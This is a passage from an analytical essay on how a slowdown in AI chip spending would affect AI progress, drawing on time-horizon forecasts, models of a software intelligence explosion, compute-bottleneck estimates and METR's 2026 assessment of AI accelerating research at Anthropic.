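New purchases would show the difference more clearly. A flat budget would buy 68 million H100e in 2028, up from 40 million in 2026, while a halved budget would buy only 34 million. If purchases fell, rents would help explain why. Rents would rise if factories or power companies couldn't deliver, because customers would compete for the existing chips. If customers no longer wanted the compute, rents would fall and some chips would sit idle.

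## How much would slower compute growth delay AI progress?

If spending on AI chips levelled off in 2027 and 2028, the leading labs would probably end 2028 about eight to ten months behind where they would otherwise have been. The gap would keep widening after that, and for abilities that are still far off it could reach several years. These estimates come from models which assume that AI researchers can at most partly make up for missing chips.

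More compute allows larger training runs, which usually produce more capable models even with the same methods, and more experiments, which lead to better methods. If experiments become scarce, software progress slows too, though with a lag, because labs keep the methods they have already found.

Nobody knows precisely how much each route contributes, because estimates of software progress differ widely. The compute needed for a given ability falls by 3x to 60x a year across published estimates, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about 9x a year for the most efficient models, with a range of 3x to 40x.

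If training compute grows 4.5x a year, it doubles 2.2 times a year. Software progress of 3.5x a year adds another 1.8 doublings of effective compute, so larger training runs account for 55% of the growth. If software progress is 9x a year, they account for about 40%. If training runs stopped growing, the pace of progress would therefore fall by roughly half even if software progress continued unchanged, and software progress would probably slow too.

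### How far software progress depends on scale

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson 2025), a guest post for Epoch AI, distinguishes compute-independent advances, which help models of every size, from compute-dependent ones, which help only large models. Josephson's team reviewed the literature and tested several methods on a small language model with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent methods together cut training compute by a factor of about 3.5. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, and Josephson estimates that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain.

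The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 has been cited as an example of progress with few chips. Its final training run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 31 million on more powerful chips. But the methods that helped DeepSeek most give larger gains with more compute, so a lab with far less compute could not have gained as much from them.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect more directly. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team looked for the source of that gain by removing modern improvements from a small model and measuring how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times that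 multiplying their separate effects would give.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated it to the size of models trained in 2023.

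| Change in method | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352x |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7x |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6x |
| Total | About 3,360x |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured in doublings. For a small training run of 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only 20x. So part of what looks like steady software progress may be a side effect of growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a modern Transformer's efficiency advantage over an LSTM rises about 63% a year simply because training runs get larger. If training runs stopped growing, that part of the measured progress would stop too.

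This is a long extrapolation from models with at most 29 million parameters, so a small error in the slope would change the 352x figure a great deal. The study stops in 2023, so it leaves out most of the progress in reasoning training, and it didn't test better training data. Two large changes in eleven years are also a small sample.

Tom Davidson, who studies the possibility of an intelligence explosion, raises a different objection. He argues that researchers might be able to predict from small experiments how a method will perform at scale, and that software progress hasn't slowed even though few developers can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that an experiment a leading lab considers small may use hundreds of H100s, more than most researchers have ever had. This disagreement matters less if compute growth slows than if compute is cut. With level spending, labs would still have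 more compute in 2028 than in 2026, so they could run all of today's experiments and larger ones. They would lose only the discoveries that need even more compute.

### From compute growth to time horizons

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates when AI systems would reach given levels of ability if compute growth slowed. It measures ability by time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

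The model has two equations and a few steps of algebra. Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, E is compute for experiments, and A is algorithmic efficiency.

| Step | Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y = F(A × C) | Time horizon depends on effective compute |
| 2 | dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ | Experiments improve algorithms, and β sets how fast ideas get harder to find |
| 3 | growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A) | s is the percentage gain in time horizon from 1% more effective compute |
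| 4 | growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E | In the long run, software progress keeps pace with experiment compute |
| 5 | growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute | If C and E grow together, they can be treated as one total |

Step 5 makes time horizon growth proportional to compute growth only if s is constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that it is because time horizons and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at steady rates between 2019 and 2025, which could not have happened in this model if s had been changing. If s is constant, halving the number of compute doublings per year also halves the number of time horizon doublings per year. Compute that had grown 3.5x a year would then grow about 1.9x, and a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every 14 months.

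Their numbers are reasonably consistent. They estimate s at 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long. With an outside estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, compute growth of 3.5x a year implies that the time horizon grows about 3.0x a year, close to the 3.3x implied by a seven-month doubling time.

Whitfill and colleagues also checked whether s is constant within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently developers had balanced model size and data. The gains seemed to level off a little for the largest models. The researchers don't consider the test decisive because it covers only two families.

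The slowdown scenario uses OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending, as The Information reported it in September 2025, and assumes that the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. OpenAI's compute would then grow at close to its old pace until about 2028 and more slowly afterward. AI would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it would reach the one-month milestone seven years later than on the old trend.

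The slowdown starts at a fixed date, so easy milestones that AI reaches while compute is still growing fast are delayed much less than hard ones that come after years of slow growth. A one-week time horizon at a 50% success rate would come just two years late. If the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, all the delays get longer, and the one-week milestone would come seven years late.

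Whitfill and colleagues rule out a software-only intelligence explosion by assumption. In their model, only experiment compute improves algorithms, so a lab could add a million AI researchers without speeding up. If its compute stopped growing, its software progress would gradually slow toward zero. They acknowledge this assumption and say the model applies only until such an explosion begins. The long delays it predicts are therefore not evidence against one.

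An appendix also accounts for growth in the number of human researchers, which had been about 1.6x a year at OpenAI. With this included, halving compute growth reduces time horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small, but it could be larger if AIs did the research, because their number could grow much faster than human staff.

### What happened to time horizons in 2026

Time horizons grew much faster in 2026 than the trend since 2019 implied. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) calculated that this trend would raise the best 50% time horizon from about five hours in late 2025 to a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, although the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

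METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On the old trend, a 40-hour time horizon would have come around August 2027.

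A doubling time of 3.6 months is growth of about 10x a year. The proportional model, with its original constants, would produce that only if R&D compute grew about 11x a year, but outside estimates for the leading labs are roughly 4x. So either something besides compute now drives much of the progress, or the labs have had a large one-time gain.

*METR Time Horizons* considers the second possibility, that reinforcement learning, the method behind reasoning training, may have temporarily raised the growth rate. Two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every seven would make time horizons about ten times as long as otherwise, the equivalent of two extra years at the old rate. If growth then returned to that rate, the proportional model could still be right, but its projections would start from a much higher level.

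AI's growing role in research could explain the first possibility. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that METR judged capabilities at Anthropic to be advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3x to 3x, and that METR thought AI's own research work probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this properly.

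Faster progress before 2028 greatly shortens the delays, because AI passes more milestones before compute slows. The table shows when AI would reach a time horizon of one work month (167 hours) if compute growth halved in January 2028. Its projections start from time horizons of 40 hours at 50% reliability in November 2026 and 3.1 hours at 80% reliability in late May. The 3.1-hour figure is for Anthropic's Mythos and comes from Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), a weak source that relies on a social media post.

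| Success rate | Doubling time until 2028 | Date if compute growth continues | Date if it halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 months | Mid-2027 | Mid-2027 |
| 50% | 7 months | February 2028 | March 2028 |
| 80% | 3.6 months | February 2028 | April 2028 |
| 80% | 7 months | October 2029 | July 2031 |

Only the last row has a long delay, and it is 21 months instead of seven years. Part of the difference comes from assuming that growth halves, which is simpler than the spending path Whitfill and colleagues used. But the four-year delay at 50% reliability has almost disappeared because AI would reach that milestone before the slowdown or just after it began.

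The exact dates depend on time horizons, which have become difficult to measure. Before the November update added longer tasks, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that uncertainty about how long people need for each task barely affects the doubling time but could make the time horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a seven-month doubling time, an error that large would move a milestone's date by about eight months.

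The steady trend may be partly due to the choice of tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people between two and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Steady growth in time horizon didn't always represent a steady gain in ability, which weakens the argument that s must be constant.

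Real work is also harder than the test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated time horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If all five came after January 2028, the delay in the last row of the table would grow from 21 months to almost five years. A compute slowdown could therefore greatly delay AI's ability to do a month of real research, even if it barely changed when AI passes a benchmark.

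### Progress with a tenth of the compute

The AI Futures Project estimated how much progress would slow if a lab suddenly lost 90% of its R&D compute. Its median estimate is that progress would be about 6x slower than if the lab's compute had stayed constant rather than kept growing, with an 80% interval of 3.5x to 8x. At that median rate, a milestone that would take a year to reach with constant compute would take about six years with a tenth as much.

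The estimate uses a modified version of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will fully automate coding and when it will reach superintelligence. It treats training as one continuous run and measures a lab's capability by its accumulated effective compute. Each year, the lab adds its training compute multiplied by its current software efficiency. The cut in compute applies equally to training, experiments and automated researchers.

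Progress falls tenfold at first, because the lab adds to its effective compute at a tenth of the old rate. It then partly recovers as software keeps improving. A simple formula gives the long-run slowdown, N:

N = (k × 10^b)^(1/(1+b))

Here k is the factor by which research effort falls, and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, doubling software efficiency makes the next doubling twice as hard.

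The formula follows from comparing the two labs when they have reached the same capability. The smaller lab is progressing N times as slowly but has only a tenth of the training compute, so its software must be 10/N times as efficient as the larger lab's. It has therefore used up more of the easy ideas, which makes further progress (10/N)^b times as hard. Its research effort is also k times smaller, so its software improves k × (10/N)^b times as slowly. In the long run, capability grows at the same rate as software, so N = k × (10/N)^b. Solving for N gives the formula.

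Suppose research effort falls by a factor of 3.16, the square root of ten, and b is 1. Then N is the square root of 31.6, so the smaller lab would progress about 5.6 times as slowly as the larger one, even though its software would be about 1.8 times as efficient at the same capability.

| Fall in research effort (k) | How fast ideas get harder (b) | Slowdown (N) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.16x | 0 | 3.2x |
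| 3.16x | 0.5 | 4.6x |
| 3.16x | 1 | 5.6x |
| 3.16x | 2 | 6.8x |
| 2.5x | 1 | 5.0x |

The last row uses a value close to the group's own, which comes partly from asking AI researchers how much ten times as much compute for experiments would help them. N can't be higher than 10 or lower than k, so the estimate stays within a fairly narrow range. In the full simulations, the estimate also changes little with the capability level at which the cut happens. The true slowdown might be somewhat larger, because the calculation assumes that a lab never has to train a new model from scratch, which some improvements require.

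Labs would keep the chips they already have in a spending slowdown, so the model's results for a freeze are more relevant. With Kokotajlo's parameters, AI fully automates coding in 2030 in the model. Freezing training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 would delay that to 2039, while freezing it at the start of 2029 would delay it only about a year, to March 2031. By 2029 the lab would already have most of the compute it needed, and the missing growth would have little time to add up.

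Two more years of growth therefore reduce the delay from nine years to one. But these dates are sensitive to modeling assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and that changing the one that controls whether time horizon growth speeds up can move the predicted date for the automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

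### Capping research compute

A lab's R&D compute can also fall while its total compute grows. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose slowing AI development by capping the share of compute that AI companies use to improve capabilities. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

A sixfold slowdown can amount to a delay of only about a year because the company's total compute keeps growing. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company uses 64% of its compute for this research, so a 15% cap would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.3. If total compute grows 4x a year, 15% of the new total would equal the old amount of research compute after about 13 months, so the cap would set research compute back by about a year. Larsen and Dean may have calculated the delay differently, but this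 arithmetic agrees with their result.

During a spending slowdown, research compute would take longer to recover from the same cap: about 22 months if the company's total compute grew only 2.2x a year.

### Why the estimates differ

Most of the disagreement comes from asking different questions.

| Source | What happens to compute | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | Growth slows from about 2028 | Growth at the 2018–2025 rate | One-month tasks at 50% come four years later |
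| AI Futures Model | Growth stops in January 2027 | Growth that slows gradually | Automated coding comes nine years later |
| AI Futures Model | Growth stops in January 2029 | Growth that slows gradually | Automated coding comes about a year later |
| AI Futures Project | R&D compute falls by 90%, then stays fixed | R&D compute fixed at its old level | Progress is about 6x slower |
| Larsen and Dean | R&D gets at most 15% from January 2027 | No cap | An intelligence explosion comes about a year later |

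The models also make different assumptions about how AI research works. Whitfill and colleagues leave out AI labor, while the AI Futures Model includes it but assumes that scarce experiments limit how much it can help. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, leaves out experiment compute instead, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed stock of chips in 49% of simulations. If that happened, slower compute growth would delay AI progress much less.

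The first two approaches give similar answers. If world chip spending stayed flat in 2027 and 2028, the compute of OpenAI and Anthropic might grow 2.2x a year instead of 4x, or 1.14 doublings a year instead of two. In the proportional model, progress would run at 57% of its normal speed, so after two years the labs would be about ten months further behind than they would otherwise be.

The formula for the tenfold cut also gives a rough answer here. If research effort falls with the square root of compute and b is 1, having c times less compute divides the speed of progress by c^0.75. By the end of 2028, the labs would have 3.3 times less compute than if it had grown 4x a year, which would divide the speed of progress by about 2.4. Because the shortage would build up gradually, progress would average about two thirds of its normal speed over the two years, leaving the labs eight months behind.

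Some of this delay would happen even if spending kept rising, because the labs can't keep taking a larger share of the world's chips. The labs could protect research by serving fewer customers. If a lab raised R&D's share of its compute from half to three quarters, it would gain about as much research compute as it would from six months of growth at 2.2x a year. But it could do this only once, and it would lose revenue it needs to pay for more chips.

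## Could AI research speed itself up without more chips?

Software progress could probably continue for some time on a fixed stock of chips, but nobody has shown that it would keep accelerating. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, and most leave out the chips that experiments need. Anthropic's research sped up in 2026, but the company's compute was also growing quickly.

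A slowdown in spending, and so in hardware growth, would make a takeoff later and slower if AI research needs ever more chips to accelerate. If research can instead accelerate on the chips a lab already owns, the slowdown might delay the start of a takeoff but wouldn't prevent a fast one.

### The software-only argument

Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that research can accelerate on existing chips. They wrote the paper for Forethought, a research organization that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

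Suppose AI systems do all of a lab's research and the number of chips stays fixed. When better algorithms make AI twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers to look for further improvements. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. Progress accelerates if software efficiency more than doubles each time the total amount of research done so far doubles, because each doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the one before. If efficiency less than doubles, each doubling takes longer.

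Researchers estimate this return by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. In Tadepalli's baseline, AI efficiency grew 2.5x each year while the labs' staff grew about 2.4x. That gives a return of 1.07, meaning that doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient.

The table shows some of the published estimates Tadepalli collects. The last column is a simple calculation of how long a thousandfold gain in efficiency (ten doublings) would take if the first doubling took four months.

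| Evidence | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Range | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 82 months |
| Tadepalli's estimate for AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 33 months |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 25 months |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 14 months |

At a return of 1.89, each doubling takes about 72% as long as the one before, while at 0.83 each takes about 15% longer. Eth and Davidson's own range is 1 to 4, so the ten doublings would take 40 months at the low end and 10 months at the high end. Three of the four ranges in the table include 1, so the evidence doesn't settle whether progress would speed up or slow down.

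Tadepalli also questions whether having more AI researchers can always make up for their being less capable. The standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. He estimates that each doubling of AI's time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people can still do. Based on recent trends, this condition looks easier to meet than the first, which is the stricter of the two in 80% of his simulations.

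Both conditions hold in the 49% of simulations mentioned earlier, though Tadepalli warns against reading that share as a probability. The result depends mostly on how fast software efficiency has been improving. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth do.

All these estimates have the same weakness when applied to a fixed stock of chips. Past software progress came from both more researchers and more compute for experiments, so an estimate that counts only the researchers overstates their contribution.

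### The bottleneck objection

AI researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. If experiments become the scarce input, adding more researchers helps less and less. Economists describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [aK^r + (1−a)L^r]^(1/r)

F is research output, K is compute for experiments, L is research labor, and a is the weight on compute. The exponent r describes how easily labor can replace compute. If r is above zero, enough labor can make up for a shortage of compute. If r is below zero, research output has a ceiling that no amount of labor can raise.

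Suppose a is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so output also starts at 1. The table shows how much output rises if labor grows and compute stays fixed.

| r | 10 times the labor | 1,000 times the labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.2 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |
| 0.2 | 3.6x | 96x | No limit |

When r is negative, L^r shrinks toward zero as L grows without limit, so F approaches a ceiling of 0.5^(1/r). That ceiling is 2 when r is −1 and 32 when r is −0.2. The difference matters a great deal for a takeoff, because with a ceiling of 2x, a million brilliant AI researchers could at most double the speed of research, and progress would slow again as ideas got harder to find. Research could run very fast for a while before slowing if the ceiling were 32x.

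Even if r is zero, so that output has no ceiling, a fixed stock of chips makes an explosion harder. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, uses a model of this kind that weights labor at 0.55 and compute at 0.45. If the labs' staff grew 2.4x a year and their research compute grew 3.5x, software efficiency would need to have grown at least 6.6x a year for AI labor alone to sustain an acceleration. Tadepalli's baseline of 2.5x is far below that, but published estimates range from 3x to 60x.

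Davidson's most important reply to the objection is that better algorithms also let each experiment use less compute, so fixed chips can run more of them. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as the number of AI researchers rises, both inputs in the formula grow together, and there is no ceiling even when r is −1. He also thinks that small experiments may be enough to predict results at scale (see the previous section).

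The first reply works only if useful experiments can stay small. If researchers must test ideas on models nearly as large as the lab's best one, each experiment uses a fixed share of the compute needed for a full training run. Better algorithms then make each experiment more informative, but they don't let the same chips run more experiments. Davidson's reply would still hold if AIs became much better than human researchers at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

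Running AI researchers also uses chips that their experiments need. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists four inputs that could run short: human labor for tasks AI can't do, compute for experiments, compute for running AI researchers, and compute for training. A lab with a fixed number of chips has to divide them among the last three.

Training a new model from scratch can also take months, so some discoveries go unused until the next run. Eth and Davidson think a lab could work around this, partly because better algorithms also shorten training. A lab could cut a four-month run to two months by giving up one doubling of effective compute, and the faster software improves, the sooner it would regain that doubling. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the training delay to the AI Futures Model in August and found that it makes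 very fast takeoffs less likely.

### Evidence from four labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labor replaces compute. They collected 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on the labs' choices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If a lab can easily replace researchers with compute, it should respond by using much more compute per researcher. If it needs both in fixed proportions, the ratio should hardly change. The elasticity of substitution, written σ, is the percentage by which the ratio of compute to labor changes when their relative price changes by 1%. The exponent in the formula is r = (σ − 1)/σ, so r is above zero when σ is above 1.

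Whitfill and Wu estimated σ twice. The first estimate uses all of a lab's research compute, regardless of experiment size. The second uses the number of experiments the lab could run at close to the scale of its largest models.

| | All research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of σ | 2.58 | −0.10, statistically no different from 0 |
| Corresponding r | 0.61 | Far below −1 |
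| Can labor replace the other input? | Yes, easily | Hardly at all |
| Software-only explosion | Possible, if returns to research are high enough | Very unlikely |

The two versions give opposite results because a unit of compute got cheaper while a frontier experiment got more expensive. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. In the first version, which uses the price of a unit of compute, labs seem to be taking advantage of a cheaper input, which suggests that compute and labor are substitutes. In the second, which uses the price of a frontier experiment, that price rose faster than wages, yet labs still spent relatively more on experiments, which suggests that labs couldn't do without them.

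Under the second version, software efficiency could explode on fixed chips only if ideas got easier to find as research went on. In that case, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the versions. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for research compute from only one lab in one year, so they assumed that every lab always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, which they admit could make the second estimate badly wrong. Taken literally, a σ of zero would mean that the labs' hiring over the decade added almost nothing to their algorithms. Their data end in 2024, and they assume that AI did none of the research before then, so the study can't show whether AIs doing research use experiments more efficiently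 than people do.

### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. A small METR team spent 11 weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). For well-specified tasks, the team estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3x to 3x.

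The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x. The estimate falls to 1.4x when METR includes models from all developers, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or other developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. METR also relied heavily on the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

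METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. AI still can't make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, so the speed-up comes mostly from AI helping people.

Reasoning training is another possible explanation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that progress had accelerated on three of four measures of AI ability, and attributed this to reasoning models. But these models first appeared in 2024, so METR's comparison period already includes much of their effect.

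In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than double if overall progress really doubled. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment.

At the growth rates in the previous section, training compute used to add 2.2 doublings of effective compute a year and software 1.8, for a total of 4. To double the total to 8 without faster growth in training compute, software would have to add 5.8 doublings a year, or 3.2 times as many as before. Cotra puts the required software speed-up at 2x to 3x, which allows for uncertainty about the overall speed-up and AI's share of it. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must rise by the square of the software speed-up, or 4x to 9x. Cotra raises this estimate to around 10x because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner.

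Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12x. Self-reports may be too optimistic, and in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt doubted an earlier figure of 4x. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Anthropic also reports that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but warns in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a personal note, Kwa (2026), who works at METR, calculates that the increase still implies a speed-up of more than 2x if the code is as good as before.

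METR's estimate is also evidence about the bottleneck. If r were −1, extra labor could at most double research output, so software progress could not have tripled without more compute for experiments. If METR's estimate is right, either labor can replace compute better than an r of −1 implies, or additional compute produced much of the increase.

### What would have happened with fixed chips?

METR's finding doesn't show that research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about 4x a year, and METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause. Anthropic could also have given its researchers much more compute for experiments.

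In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that it probably did. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so a lab gains by increasing its R&D compute in proportion. With Greenblatt's weights, labor would account for 55% of the resulting speed-up and compute for 45%. Applying the 55% share to METR's 80% makes AI directly responsible for 44% of the acceleration.

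This is a prediction of what a sensible lab would do, because Anthropic hasn't published its R&D compute. AI's share would be higher if Anthropic couldn't afford to add that many chips, and it was paying high prices for short-term compute contracts in 2026. But its researchers did feel a shortage. One told METR that they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", according to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

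We can use the same model to roughly estimate how much less research Anthropic would have done if its compute had stopped growing in October 2025. If R&D compute grew 4x over the next year, it averaged about 2.2 times its starting level. Without that growth, research output that year would have been lower by a factor of about 1.4.

| Doublings of effective compute per year | Before October 2025 | Since then | If compute had stopped growing |
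|---|---|---|---|
| From larger training runs | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 |
| From software | 1.8 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| Total | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.1 |

On these assumptions, AI's help would have roughly made up for a complete halt in compute growth. Anthropic would have kept improving its models at about the old pace, but not twice as fast. The calculation is probably somewhat optimistic, because some of the new chips also ran the AI systems that helped the researchers. It also relies on METR's central estimate and assumes that r is zero. If r is negative, software progress on fixed chips would have been slower.

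Four doublings a year from software alone would still be more than twice the old rate. That rate would then rise or fall depending on the returns to research, which can't be determined from one year of data from a company with rapidly growing compute. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but a lab that expects to keep adding chips might not run into one.

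### The AI Futures Project's new forecast

The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters expect that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than stop using AI. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

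In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August he had moved it again, to November 2027. He still gave even odds then that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, which was the earliest forecast in the group.

The group calculates from METR's figures that AI is speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*. The forecasters then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

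| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up from each point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that reach 1.7x by November 2026 | February 2027 |

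The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because most of the methods depend on METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data. The last result also relies on a small share of the model's runs. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7x in November. The remaining runs are those in which automation was already moving unusually fast, and they are the wrong ones to keep if METR's estimate is too high.

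Tadepalli's argument would lower the starting point. If AI directly caused 44% of a doubling in the pace of progress, its contribution would be about 1.4x instead of 1.7x. The group's dates would then be too early, though perhaps not by much if labs keep adding R&D compute as fast as AI makes it useful.

A superhuman AI researcher wouldn't guarantee an intelligence explosion if the number of chips stayed fixed. The group also consulted a simple model by Davidson that gives superintelligence in about a year, but only by assuming that research can accelerate without more chips. The other forecasts extend trends from a period when the labs' compute was growing about 4x a year, so they assume that compute will keep growing. That is fairly safe for a 2027 date, because even flat chip spending would nearly double the world's stock of compute that year.

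## Would a spending slowdown refute the fast scenarios or only postpone them?

A spending slowdown by the end of 2028 would mostly postpone the fast scenarios, not refute them. It would be strong evidence against a fast takeoff only if spending fell because customers found AI much less useful than investors had expected. A slowdown caused by a chip shortage, a war or a decision by developers to hold back would reveal little about what AI can eventually do. And if a takeoff begins in 2027, as some forecasters now expect, the spending figures for 2028 will come too late to help predict it.

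### The claims inside a fast scenario

A fast scenario combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three of them: that AI will soon automate most AI research, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world soon after. To judge a slowdown, we also need to separate when AI research would be automated from whether present methods (training large neural networks with more and more compute) can automate it at all.

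| Claim | What a spending slowdown would mean for it |
|---|---|
| AI automates AI research by about 2028 | Less likely, because labs would have less compute |
| Present methods can automate AI research at all | Depends on why spending slowed |
| Superintelligence follows within a year or two | Little change if research can speed up on existing chips, but a slower takeoff if it can't |
| Superintelligence soon transforms the world | Almost nothing |

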